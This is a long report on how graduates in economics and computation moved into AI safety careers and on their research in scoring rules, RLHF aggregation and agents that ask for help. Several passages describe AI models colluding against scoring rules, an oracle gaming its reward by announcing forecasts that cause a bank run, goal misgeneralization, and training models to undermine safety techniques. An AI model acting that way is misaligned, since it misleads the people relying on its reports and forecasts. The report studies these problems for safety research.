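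In 2022 he interned at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC had described its hiring process in a December 2021 post, *ARC is hiring*. Applicants filled in a short form, had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at the Berkeley office. ARC preferred to add a longer trial if the applicant could manage one. Interns earned $15,000 a month, or $45,000 for three months. For comparison, the Cooperative AI Foundation now tops up its best applicants' income to at most $40,000 a year.

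Neyman then returned to Columbia, finished his doctorate in 2024 and joined ARC as a researcher. On his website, he says his work there aims to develop an algorithm that learns explanations of surprising behaviour in neural networks. He also lists a paper he wrote with Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, and Mark Xu. In a post about 2025, Neyman wrote that ARC was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since his internship.

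His current job is uncertain. His website still listed him at ARC in July 2026, as did Roughgarden in August, but he is not among the five full-time researchers on ARC's staff list of 20 September. The list can't simply be old, because it shows Christiano as executive director, and he announced his return to that job in a post that alludes to the hacking of Hugging Face in July. Neyman may have left ARC, or he may work there part-time or in some other capacity.

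In October 2025 ARC was still using trials. It advertised visits of one to three months and expected to invite between a third and a half of the visitors to stay. It would hire someone without a visit only if their research record was easy to assess. Someone who gives up a job for the visit will therefore probably have to look for another. A doctoral student risks much less, because they can return to their degree and usually their stipend. That is a good reason to visit before finishing the thesis, as Neyman did.

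### Niklas Lauffer and Google DeepMind

Lauffer began researching the safety of autonomous systems as an undergraduate in Austin. He then interned at NASA's Ames Research Center and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, before finishing his doctorate at Berkeley in May 2026.

On 2 July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that he would join Google DeepMind as a research scientist. He had not started at that point, and no later announcement confirms that he has. The job is to enforce safety guarantees on language model agents that act in the real world. For instance, a company might want to guarantee that an agent able to read its invoices never pays one without approval.

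Lauffer says he is pleased with the job because he can apply his safety research to systems that billions of people use, and because he considers interaction among agents a critical part of making any single agent safe. He therefore regards the move as a continuation of his doctoral work. He also hopes that cooperative AI will change how companies test their models. Most tests are fixed sets of problems, which developers can optimize for, and he would like more tests in which the other agents change their behaviour too.

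### Rishi Gupta's years between Stanford and Anthropic

Rishi Gupta, the other person here who has worked at a frontier lab, got there without safety training. He was a doctoral student of Roughgarden's at Stanford from 2011 to 2016. The papers he lists from those years cover the structure of dense networks, telling several random processes apart in mixed data, and choosing the best algorithm for a particular application; none is about AI safety. He spent three summers in data analysis at Dropbox, Quora and a marketplace for freelancers, and two in algorithms research at Microsoft and Google.

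After graduating, Gupta became the first employee of Zulip, which makes open-source team chat software. He writes that he designed its analytics and billing systems, set product priorities and wrote over 100 help articles. In 2019 he moved to Airtable, whose software lets companies build internal applications with little programming. He first worked on attracting customers and later on the speed of the company's database.

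Roughgarden lists Rishi Gupta at Anthropic without a role. *Rishi Gupta*, an entry in the third-party directory The Org, gives his title as member of technical staff. The entry is weak evidence of his title, and the title would reveal little about his role because AI companies give it to both engineers and researchers. Oesterheld has the same title at Redwood.

Whatever he does there, his years of building software are probably a better explanation for the hire than anything he learned about game theory.

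### Ben Plaut: from fair division to safety by way of Lyft

Plaut began his career in economics and computation. His undergraduate thesis at Carnegie Mellon, under Tuomas Sandholm, was about kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. At Stanford from 2016 to 2021, he studied how to divide resources fairly.

One of his papers with Roughgarden is about dividing goods that can't be split. If two sisters inherit a house and a painting, the one who gets the painting will probably envy the other. Researchers therefore settle for a weaker standard, which allows envy if it would disappear once the envious person ignored a single item in the other's share. Giving each sister one item meets this standard, because the house is the only thing in the other sister's share.

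Plaut joined the ride-hailing company Lyft as a data scientist in June 2021. He helped lead a project with more than 30 people and developed a new way of matching riders with drivers, work that was close to his training. He also gave colleagues an introductory talk on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

Plaut left Lyft in May 2023 and started that September as a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He still held the post in June 2026.

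Plaut writes on his website that he wants to use his career to do good and to help make technology safe. As a doctoral student he pursued this through economics, studying how markets and algorithms can produce good outcomes even when people are selfish. He then grew increasingly concerned about the pace of AI development and moved to AI safety. His worries range from serious errors by language models to society-wide catastrophe, and he notes that his research doesn't cover all of them. He doesn't explain why he chose a university over a company or a nonprofit.

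### Professors who added alignment to their research

A professor can start working on safety without changing jobs, so the date of the switch is often unclear. Nika Haghtalab finished her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2018, and Procaccia now lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley. By August 2024 she was supervising Mark Bedaywi jointly with Russell. She never had to leave her field or take a junior post in another one.

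Paul Gölz finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2022 and is an assistant professor of operations research at Cornell. His paper with Haghtalab and Yang on human feedback examines a question that voting theorists had long asked about elections, and he could study it with methods he already used.

Daniel Halpern began working on alignment earlier in his career. He was already presenting himself as an alignment researcher when he applied for faculty jobs, before finishing at Harvard in 2025, and Toronto's computer science department hired him. One successful application doesn't show that every department would welcome the subject, and Halpern also had a conventional record in social choice.

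These three took less risk than Neyman or Plaut. But it is harder to tell how much time they spend on safety, and none of them works for an organization whose main purpose is to reduce the dangers of AI.

### Two co-authors who stayed with markets

Some of these researchers' collaborators took the more usual jobs. Inbal Talgam-Cohen, whose 2015 thesis under Roughgarden was about designing markets, wrote a paper on auctions with Neyman and three others in 2019. She is an associate professor at Tel Aviv University. Kostas Kollias, who also finished under Roughgarden in 2015, wrote a paper with Plaut in 2020 about fair matching in two-sided markets. Roughgarden lists him as a research scientist at Google.

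Neither listing connects them with AI safety, although they could still write an occasional paper on it. Two people who prove the same theorems about markets can evidently want quite different careers, so a doctoral publication list is a poor guide to who will move into AI safety.

### Time, trials and thesis topics

| Person | Doctorate finished | First known safety work | Safety programme or internship during the doctorate | Thesis research about AI safety | Latest listing |
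|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | By August 2026 | 2016 | Future of Life Institute class of 2023 | Yes | Redwood Research, August 2026 |
| Lauffer | May 2026 | During the doctorate | Cooperative AI Foundation fellowship | Yes | Due to join Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
| Neyman | 2024 | 2022 | ARC internship | No | ARC, August 2026; not on its September staff list |
| Plaut | 2021 | September 2023 | None listed | No | Berkeley postdoc, June 2026 |
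| Haghtalab | 2018 | By August 2024 | None listed | No | Berkeley professor, August 2026 |

Gupta isn't in the table because nobody has confirmed that he works on safety.

Oesterheld, Lauffer and Neyman seem to have gone more or less directly from the doctorate to a safety job or an offer of one. Neyman did so with a thesis that wasn't about AI safety, which suggests that an internship can make up for an unrelated topic. ARC had seen him work for some months, so it didn't have to guess from his forecasting papers how he would do on neural networks. However, ARC does unusually theoretical research, and an employer that wanted someone to run experiments might have been less impressed.

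Plaut worked at Lyft for two years before moving into AI safety. Judging by his own account, the delay had more to do with when he decided to move than with how hard it was to move without safety training. He became concerned about AI gradually, and by his dates he had a safety post four months after leaving Lyft. However, the move took him from a company to a fixed-term university post, and he was still in it almost three years later.

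Haghtalab's six-year gap is different from the others. Few people in her field were writing about language models when she finished her doctorate in 2018, and if she had started earlier, she would have worked on a different subject from her current one.

### Why choose a small nonprofit?

Christiano (2026) gives the most detailed recent argument for working at a safety nonprofit in *Returning to ARC*. He says most current alignment research tries to shape what models learn from training, prevent harmful behaviour, or detect misalignment. He thinks highly of this work but sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks many of them would fail for the same reasons.

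Suppose ten teams each have a method with a 25 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail about once in a million cases. If they all depend on the same assumption, all ten fail in 25 per cent of cases, and an eleventh team that makes the same assumption does not lower that risk. A researcher choosing a job might therefore do more good working on a method that is less likely to succeed but would fail for different reasons.

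ARC is making a bet of this kind. Christiano gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. After allowing for what might happen anyway and for smaller benefits along the way, he estimates that the work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He considers that an exceptional return for such a small group. These are his own judgments, and he published them in a post that also advertised jobs at ARC. The argument about shared assumptions is sound even if his numbers are wrong, but it supports any research that would fail for different reasons, including research at universities.

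A recent graduate also has to consider the 90 per cent chance that the approach fails. Christiano expects that if it is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Finding out early is good for research, because people can move on to something better, but it is harder on someone who has just turned down an assistant professorship to join. The pay partly makes up for this risk. ARC advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most people in both 2021 and 2025.

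### The case for a frontier lab and one resignation

Lauffer joined Google DeepMind because so many people use its systems, and a university or nonprofit would find it hard to reach as many. A professor who finds a better way to restrain an agent has to persuade a company to adopt it, while an employee has to persuade colleagues, who can try it on the company's models the same week.

The employee also has to accept what the company does with those models. Alex Turner was not trained in economics and computation, but his path overlaps with Lauffer's because he was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI before he worked on safety at Google DeepMind. He resigned over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner objected that the contract had no binding restrictions against autonomous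 weapons and mass surveillance.

Turner also believes that technical alignment research is going better than expected. He objected to how the models were used, which safety researchers at a company seldom decide. A professor who dislikes a sponsor can refuse the grant and keep the job. Oesterheld's arrangement, with a nonprofit as employer and a frontier lab as collaborator, may offer some of the same protection, although a nonprofit that relies on a lab's cooperation isn't fully independent of it.

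### For and against a university

The usual argument against academic posts is that time is short. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes the view of someone who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to take off within two years. Such a person feels a need to act and can't see the point of standing around writing papers.

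Training students takes longer still. If Halpern takes on a doctoral student when his post begins in 2027, that student will probably finish around 2032. That is too late on a two-year forecast, but if the forecast is twenty years, training students is one of the best things he could do, because each may go on to do decades of research. The forecast matters less for the papers students write during their doctorates. Lauffer's began to appear in 2022, about a year after he started at Berkeley, and other researchers could use them without waiting for him to graduate.

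Universities also expose safety research to critics from outside the field. Transformer describes how safety researchers have built a separate system where young people can get training and funding, and publish their work, without leaving the field's "ideological island". That system is fast, and several of the people here started in it. But a referee at EC who has never thought about AI safety may notice an assumption that everyone at a safety organization shares. By Christiano's reasoning, shared assumptions make many methods fail together.

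Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. University researchers can do a good deal of this if they have access to models good enough to be worth understanding.

Researchers can also share their work before an academic venue publishes it. In February 2024, five months after he arrived at Berkeley, Plaut released a paper with Russell and Hanlin Zhu on how a learning system can avoid catastrophe by asking for help. The machine learning conference ICML published it in 2025. Reviewers had time to examine the proofs, and the paper had already been available to read for over a year.

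## Skills that carried over

Plaut's doctoral papers are about dividing resources, and his safety papers are about machines that learn. In both, he states his assumptions exactly and proves what follows from them. Other graduates in economics and computation could reuse some of the subject matter as well as the method, especially the theories of honest forecasting and voting.

### Paying for honest forecasts

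A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster so that she earns the most on average by reporting her true probability. A common one is the quadratic score. If she reports a probability p, it pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 receives 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry, which averages 0.79. If she reports 0.9, she receives 0.99 or 0.19, which averages 0.75. In general, if the true chance is q and she reports p, her average payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². She controls only p, so she maximizes her average payment by reporting p = q, which makes the last term zero.

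Three of the seven technical chapters in Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) are about experts who respond to incentives. Every proper scoring rule rewards honesty, so he compares them by how well they encourage precise forecasts.

Paying several experts separately also lets them profit by colluding. Suppose one believes the chance of an event is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.8. If both are honest, the quadratic score pays them 1.80 in total if the event happens and 1.00 if it doesn't. If both report 0.7, they get 1.82 or 1.02. Colluding earns them 0.02 more either way, and whoever pays them no longer learns what each one believes. Economists call a guaranteed profit like this arbitrage, and Neyman constructs payments that prevent it while still rewarding honesty.

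Copies of one AI model might be able to collude easily in this way, so the result could matter for safety. But Neyman doesn't mention paying forecasters when he describes his work at ARC, so the link between these chapters and his safety job is weak.

### When the forecast changes the event

Oesterheld has applied scoring rules directly to a safety problem. Some researchers have proposed building "oracle" AI systems, which make predictions but don't pursue goals of their own. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, which Oesterheld and his co-authors posted in December 2022, shows that training an oracle with a proper scoring rule, the seemingly obvious method, doesn't guarantee accurate predictions when people react to them.

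Suppose a system announces a probability p that a new toy will sell out, and shoppers react so that the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that is still accurate after people react to it, called a fixed point, is 0.5. It scores 0.75 on average. If the system announces 1, the chance rises to 0.9. That forecast is slightly wrong, but it scores 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9.

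The formula for the average payment shows why. Announcing 1 lowers the system's average payment by 0.01 through the accuracy term, (p − q)². But it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces q(1 − q) from 0.25 to 0.09 and raises the average payment by 0.16. In this example the average payment is 0.75 + 0.6(p − 0.5)², so it is lowest for the only accurate forecast, 0.5.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. A rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. The 2023 conference version of *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, proves that every strictly proper rule fails to reward honesty in some cases where forecasts do have influence. This is true even when there is exactly one fixed point, meaning a forecast that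 matches the probabilities that result from it. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the highest-scoring forecast. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

One example is a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money partly because of the prediction, so the announced probability matches the resulting one only at the fixed points of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under the formula used for the readers' reaction, the system gets its best expected quadratic score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95 per cent likely.

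For an event with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the best forecast as accurate as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But the stakes then vary enormously, so a forecaster might gain millions of dollars by being accurate near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

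Their other remedy is to change how the system learns. At each step, the trainer treats the chance produced by the last forecast as fixed and rewards the system for matching it. In the toy example, a forecast of 1 produces a chance of 0.9, so the next forecast is 0.9. That forecast produces a chance of 0.82, and later forecasts gradually approach 0.5. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) develops this approach. It makes the forecasts honest, though not necessarily harmless. In the bank example, a system that starts above 60 per cent would move towards the fixed point at 90 per cent, and its accurate warning would help cause the run.

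Companies already train language models with a strictly proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. People wrote most of the training text before the model tried to predict it, so the model can't influence that text. The problem would arise if a company rewarded a model for forecasts that people then acted on.

This is mechanism design applied to an AI system, so the link to doctoral training is very direct. Oesterheld and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Neyman and others in connection with the open question of whether an oracle would use computing power to increase its influence over the world.

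### Decision theory as a test for language models

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose. It becomes difficult when someone can predict the choice, or when copies of the agent face the same choice. Both situations are more likely for AI systems than for people, because a developer can run the same model many times.

Oesterheld wrote most of the questions in DTBench, a multiple-choice test of how well language models reason about such situations. It has 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes. Emery Cooper, another specialist at Redwood Research, checked all 407 independently.

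According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, one of the attitude questions is about Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box yields $990,000 on average, and taking both yields $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what the predictor did, therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the open box adds $1,000 whatever the closed one contains.

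Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so DTBench doesn't score this kind of question. But a model can calculate what each theory recommends without deciding which one it prefers. For example, if the predictor were right only 50.01 per cent of the time, the closed box alone would be worth $500,100 on average and both boxes $500,900. Both theories would then recommend taking both boxes.

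Random guessing would get 40 per cent of the scored questions right. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent right, or all but about eight. The test is now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

DTBench counts for 20 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent comes from 567 checks of whether a model's answers are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A. The other 60 per cent depends on how closely a model's ratings of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk match those of human experts. Because the experts differ somewhat, Cooper and colleagues put the highest realistic score on the whole index at about 91. Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6, give or take 2.1.

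The purpose is to find out how far AI systems can help with safety questions that experiments can't settle. The biggest weakness is that one person, Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. As a check, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Despite this serious effort, a model could still lose points for disagreeing with a small group of researchers who think alike.

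Oesterheld used his knowledge of decision theory here, but he began acquiring it before his doctorate. He was already posting about Newcomb-like problems in June 2015, before he joined Conitzer's laboratory.

### Raters who disagree

Voting theorists have probably had the easiest transition. The Borda count result showed that some methods for training language models on human feedback are voting rules under other names.

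Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average satisfaction this training can lose when users disagree. They assume that each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that these values are comparable between people. Users sometimes pick the answer they like less, but they do so less often when the difference in value is larger. The chance of picking x over y is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the value of x minus the value of y, and a larger β means more reliable choices.

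Suppose β is 5, and 70 per cent of users value answer A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 30 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. The first group picks A about 82 per cent of the time, and the second picks B about 99 per cent of the time. A wins 57 per cent of all comparisons, so the model learns to rank A above B, even though A is worth only 0.21 to the average user and B is worth 0.30. The second group's preference is more than three times as strong, but this barely affects the comparisons because the rate at which users pick B can't exceed 100 per cent.

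Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value that a method achieves. In this example the ratio is 0.30/0.21, or about 1.4, but other examples are worse. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many users there are. For β = 5 this bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get at most about 39 per cent of the value they could have had.

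The method of Munos and colleagues, which treats training as a game, achieves this limit. When β is large, the worst case for the usual method is at least about twice as bad. If the developer restricts how far training can move the model from its starting point, as companies commonly do, the usual method's worst case grows exponentially with β, while the game-based method keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model the restriction allows.

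With the usual method, an answer can look good because raters mostly compared it with bad ones. If a developer doesn't choose the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β. The alternative method's guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer chooses the pairs.

A developer with varied users has a reason to try the alternative method, or at least to choose comparison pairs more carefully. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by users' votes, combine the votes in a similar way and may have the same problem. These are worst-case results, and the paper doesn't establish how much value a typical company loses. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time, assumes the model can learn the best response to each, and doesn't cover how the model applies what it has learned to new prompts.

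The methods come directly from social choice. Procaccia, Gölz's doctoral adviser, co-wrote a 2006 paper on distortion and a 2011 paper that Gölz and colleagues built on. In the 2011 model, people vote for an option with a probability equal to its value to them, so counting the votes estimates the total value. With pairwise choices, the probability follows a curve, and simply counting votes no longer estimates the total value. Gölz and colleagues enclosed the curve between two straight lines to recover a weaker version of the argument.

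NeurIPS published the paper in 2025, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) has since extended the idea to groups of users.

### Proofs about agents that ask for help

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. A program that recommends films can try everything to see what people like, but a surgical robot can't. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor for help. They want its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while it asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

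This is much harder than being right on average. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and his co-authors first prove that the task is impossible in general. They divide the situations into many small regions, so that an agent can't use the right action in one region to work out the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough period catastrophe becomes almost certain.

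The task is possible assuming that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn, and that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes. Asking for help limits how bad each mistake can be, because the agent acts alone only when it has already received advice about a similar situation. Together, these limits make the total extra risk approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows.

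An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless; a robot that never leaves its charger is one example. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also perform well when some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions. The agent never observes the risks, so its method has to work for every pattern of risk that fits the assumptions. One of those patterns could represent the chance of losing access to a valuable opportunity, so the method must protect the agent's opportunities too.

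The bound on requests for help rises with the number of features needed to describe a situation. With n features and T decisions, it grows roughly like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million decisions, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 requests with one feature and about 534,000 with ten. With a hundred it is about 934,000, so the agent might save the mentor little work. A real agent may need less help than the bound allows, though the proof doesn't guarantee it.

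Fair division contributed nothing obvious to these results, and Plaut's doctorate helped mainly by giving him practice in building models and proving theorems. The wider field contributed more, since the 2024 proof relies on Haghtalab's research on learning from inputs that an adversary only partly controls, including a lemma from her doctoral thesis.

### Explaining a network without testing it a trillion times

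Neyman's thesis is generally about how to form reasonable beliefs without all the information or computing power that a perfect reasoner would have. This subject connects it more closely to neural networks than its chapters on experts suggest.

His example is a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1 per cent. If a second test of the same quality is also positive and its errors are independent of the first test's, the probability rises to about 9 per cent. If the second test always repeats the first, the probability stays at about 1 per cent. A patient who doesn't know how the tests are related still has to judge how likely the disease is.

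*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, describes a similar problem for AI systems. Testing a model on random inputs might establish that it does something terrible less than once in a million cases. But billions of people may use the model for years, so a developer might want assurance that the rate is closer to one in 10³⁰, and no one can run that many tests. ARC therefore tries to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal structure, at least as accurately as testing would.

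Suppose such an analysis shows that a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability below one in 10¹⁰. If they are independent, the probability of all three is below one in 10³⁰. If they always occur together, the upper bound is only one in 10¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times greater. As with the medical tests, the result depends heavily on how the pieces of evidence are related.

The last technical chapter of Neyman's thesis is about estimating the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, by reasoning about its structure. It includes a section on detecting anomalies in neural networks, which makes it the only part of the thesis that bears on AI safety. The chapter is much closer to his later job than his work on scoring rules is. But he thanks Christiano, Hilton and Xu, all ARC researchers, among his collaborators, so the chapter isn't purely a product of his training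 in economics and computation.

### Do idealized models apply to trained networks?

One could accept every theorem here and still doubt that it helps much in understanding a real language model, because nobody can write down how a model's forecasts will affect the world or list the features that make it treat two situations as similar. The visitor to ARC had known it as unusually theoretical and had struggled to connect its earlier ideas to experiments on existing models.

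After two weeks there, the same visitor found the daily work surprisingly concrete. Researchers argued at a whiteboard about specific mathematical problems and could try the agenda on small examples. That answers the complaint that the work is vague, but success on small examples doesn't show that the methods will work on a model with billions of parameters.

Plaut and colleagues reply that their agent doesn't need a list of the relevant features, only a way to recognize that a situation is unlike those it has had advice about. Researchers already have methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the task remains difficult. Plaut and colleagues also assume a reliable mentor, and they suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications that lack one.

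Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are toy models and that their view of safety is simplistic, because it treats an incentive to be honest as good and every other incentive as a problem.

I think the objection is much stronger against guarantees than against impossibility results. A guarantee covers a real system only if the system meets all the assumptions, and a trained network may violate one without anyone noticing. An impossibility result needs only one case in which a method fails. If a scoring rule can reward a false forecast about a single event with two outcomes, a developer can't assume it will reward honesty in more complicated cases. But the result doesn't show how often the failure will occur, and finding that out requires studying real systems.

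Plaut aims for methods that have a theoretical basis and that he can test on current systems. He has co-written papers on agents that ask for help in video games and on language model agents that can quit a task when continuing seems unsafe. These experiments can show whether asking for help or quitting is useful when a theorem's assumptions hold only roughly, but they can't confirm that the assumptions hold for more advanced systems.

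## Skills that had to be learned afresh

Plaut could use the methods he already had to prove theorems about agents that ask for help. But someone has to train such agents to find out whether they work, and a core graduate can finish a doctorate without training a neural network. Most safety employers want people who have trained one.

### What employers ask for

Anthropic's alignment team looks for "significant" engineering experience, some experience of experimental AI research and some familiarity with AI safety, according to its advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was online in January 2026. One typical project is to test the team's safety techniques by training a language model to undermine them. The company doesn't require a doctorate, and it conducts all interviews in the programming language Python.

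Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires at least three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. A doctorate in the theory of learning might count towards that, but one on auctions probably wouldn't. Research scientists need engineering too. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) requires experience in a frontier AI research and development environment, which a new graduate could hardly have without an internship.

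The nonprofits look for similar skills. Redwood Research expects experience with machine learning and software engineering for technical jobs. For example, its staff sometimes have to run many AI agents at once, each in its own isolated software environment, according to a copy of its *Member of Technical Staff* listing on another jobs site. Applicants for FAR AI's *Senior Research Engineer* role can offer one of several specialisms, including high-performance computing, such as training a model across several machines.

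According to MATS's *Redwood Research*, the mentors also want people who are "fast at empirical ML iteration", which means running an experiment, looking at the result and quickly running a better one.

| Requirement | Who wants it | Would a core graduate normally meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, or equivalent experience | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Mathematics or quantitative reasoning | FAR AI, Redwood's mentors at MATS | Yes |
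| Software or machine learning engineering | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research | No |
| Experiments on AI models | Anthropic, Redwood Research | No |
| Training large models | Google DeepMind (preferred) | No |
| Computing clusters | Anthropic (optional), FAR AI (one specialism) | No |
| Knowledge of AI safety, or a deep interest in it | Anthropic, Redwood Research | Only with separate safety training |
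| Fast work, often in a team | Anthropic, Redwood's mentors at MATS | Partly |
| Clear communication | Redwood Research | Mostly, through papers and talks |

The last column is a judgement about a typical graduate. Someone who had spent two summers at a software company would do better.

MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organizations strongly preferred "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. MATS had already reported this preference at the frontier labs in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (May 2024).

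A theorist may also have to change how she writes. EC reviewers take about three months to assess a finished paper, but a colleague waiting to plan the next experiment needs a short account of the last one, even if it failed. Anthropic prefers people who like fast-moving joint projects to long solo ones, and its researchers write blog posts as well as papers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI organizations for *Survey results* (2025), and they strongly recommended publishing projects and blog posts, because employers need to see that an applicant can do the work. A core graduate will have published plenty, but a paper full of proofs is poor evidence that its author can run an experiment. An adviser's reference may not help much either. MATS Research heard the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant", and employers gave much more weight to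 the opinion of a safety researcher they knew.

Oesterheld's own stream at MATS is less strict, at least on paper, since MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* lists no requirements. Much of the work is writing datasets, which itself takes careful reasoning, or testing ways to train models and measuring whether they reason better. A game theorist could start on the datasets immediately. Some projects concern how AI systems reason about decision theory, and Oesterheld expects only a small minority of fellows to have the right skills for those. Graduates of his old laboratory would be obvious candidates.

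In October 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for people with a strong background in theory, or with some theory and some experience of machine learning experiments, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants on the theory side took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, had a short non-technical phone call and then spent a day at the office. ARC's researchers work mostly on their own and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating. A core graduate would find nearly all of this familiar. But ARC had only four permanent staff at the time, so it can hire very few of the people who would suit it.

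### Plaut's move from proofs to experiments

During his doctorate, Plaut wrote *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) with Roughgarden. They studied a stricter version of the fairness standard in the example of the house and the painting. It allows one sister to envy the other only if ignoring any single item in the other's share, no matter which, would end the envy. Suppose the sisters also inherit a vase, and both value the house at 10, the painting at 3 and the vase at 1. If one sister gets the house and the vase, the other can end her envy by ignoring the house but not by ignoring the vase, so the division fails the stricter standard. Giving the vase to the sister with the painting fixes this. The paper consists of definitions and theorems, and a reader can check it by hand.

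Plaut had to learn about language models and video-game agents when he changed fields, but he already knew how to write and test code. As an intern at Google in 2020, he programmed a reinforcement learning algorithm for routing, proved a bound on its regret and measured the regret in tests. At Lyft, he used machine learning to match riders with drivers and wrote principles for sound experiments, which more than 20 colleagues used.

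His first paper on language models, written with Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh, was *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (February 2024). A calibrated model is right, for example, 90 per cent of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 90 per cent. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time when it assigns 95 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time when it assigns 75, its probabilities are too high, but a developer can still use them to decide when the model should decline to answer. The subject is familiar from the study of honest forecasting. The project was also a manageable first one, because the three could test existing models without training any.

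The next project did involve training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* appeared in October 2024, written by Trinh (lead author), Nguyen, Mohamad Danesh of McGill University and Plaut (senior author). The team used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, so the agent learns to go right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and keeps going.

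The researchers trained a second agent as a mentor, on levels with the coin in varied places. They had the first agent ask the mentor for help whenever it seemed uncertain, for instance when even its most likely action had an unusually low probability. They compared five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and with all five the agent got the coin more often than without help.

Trinh and colleagues found that the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, which undercut what had looked like a success. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better. They also tested a program that detects unusual images or internal states, and it did only about as well as the random agent.

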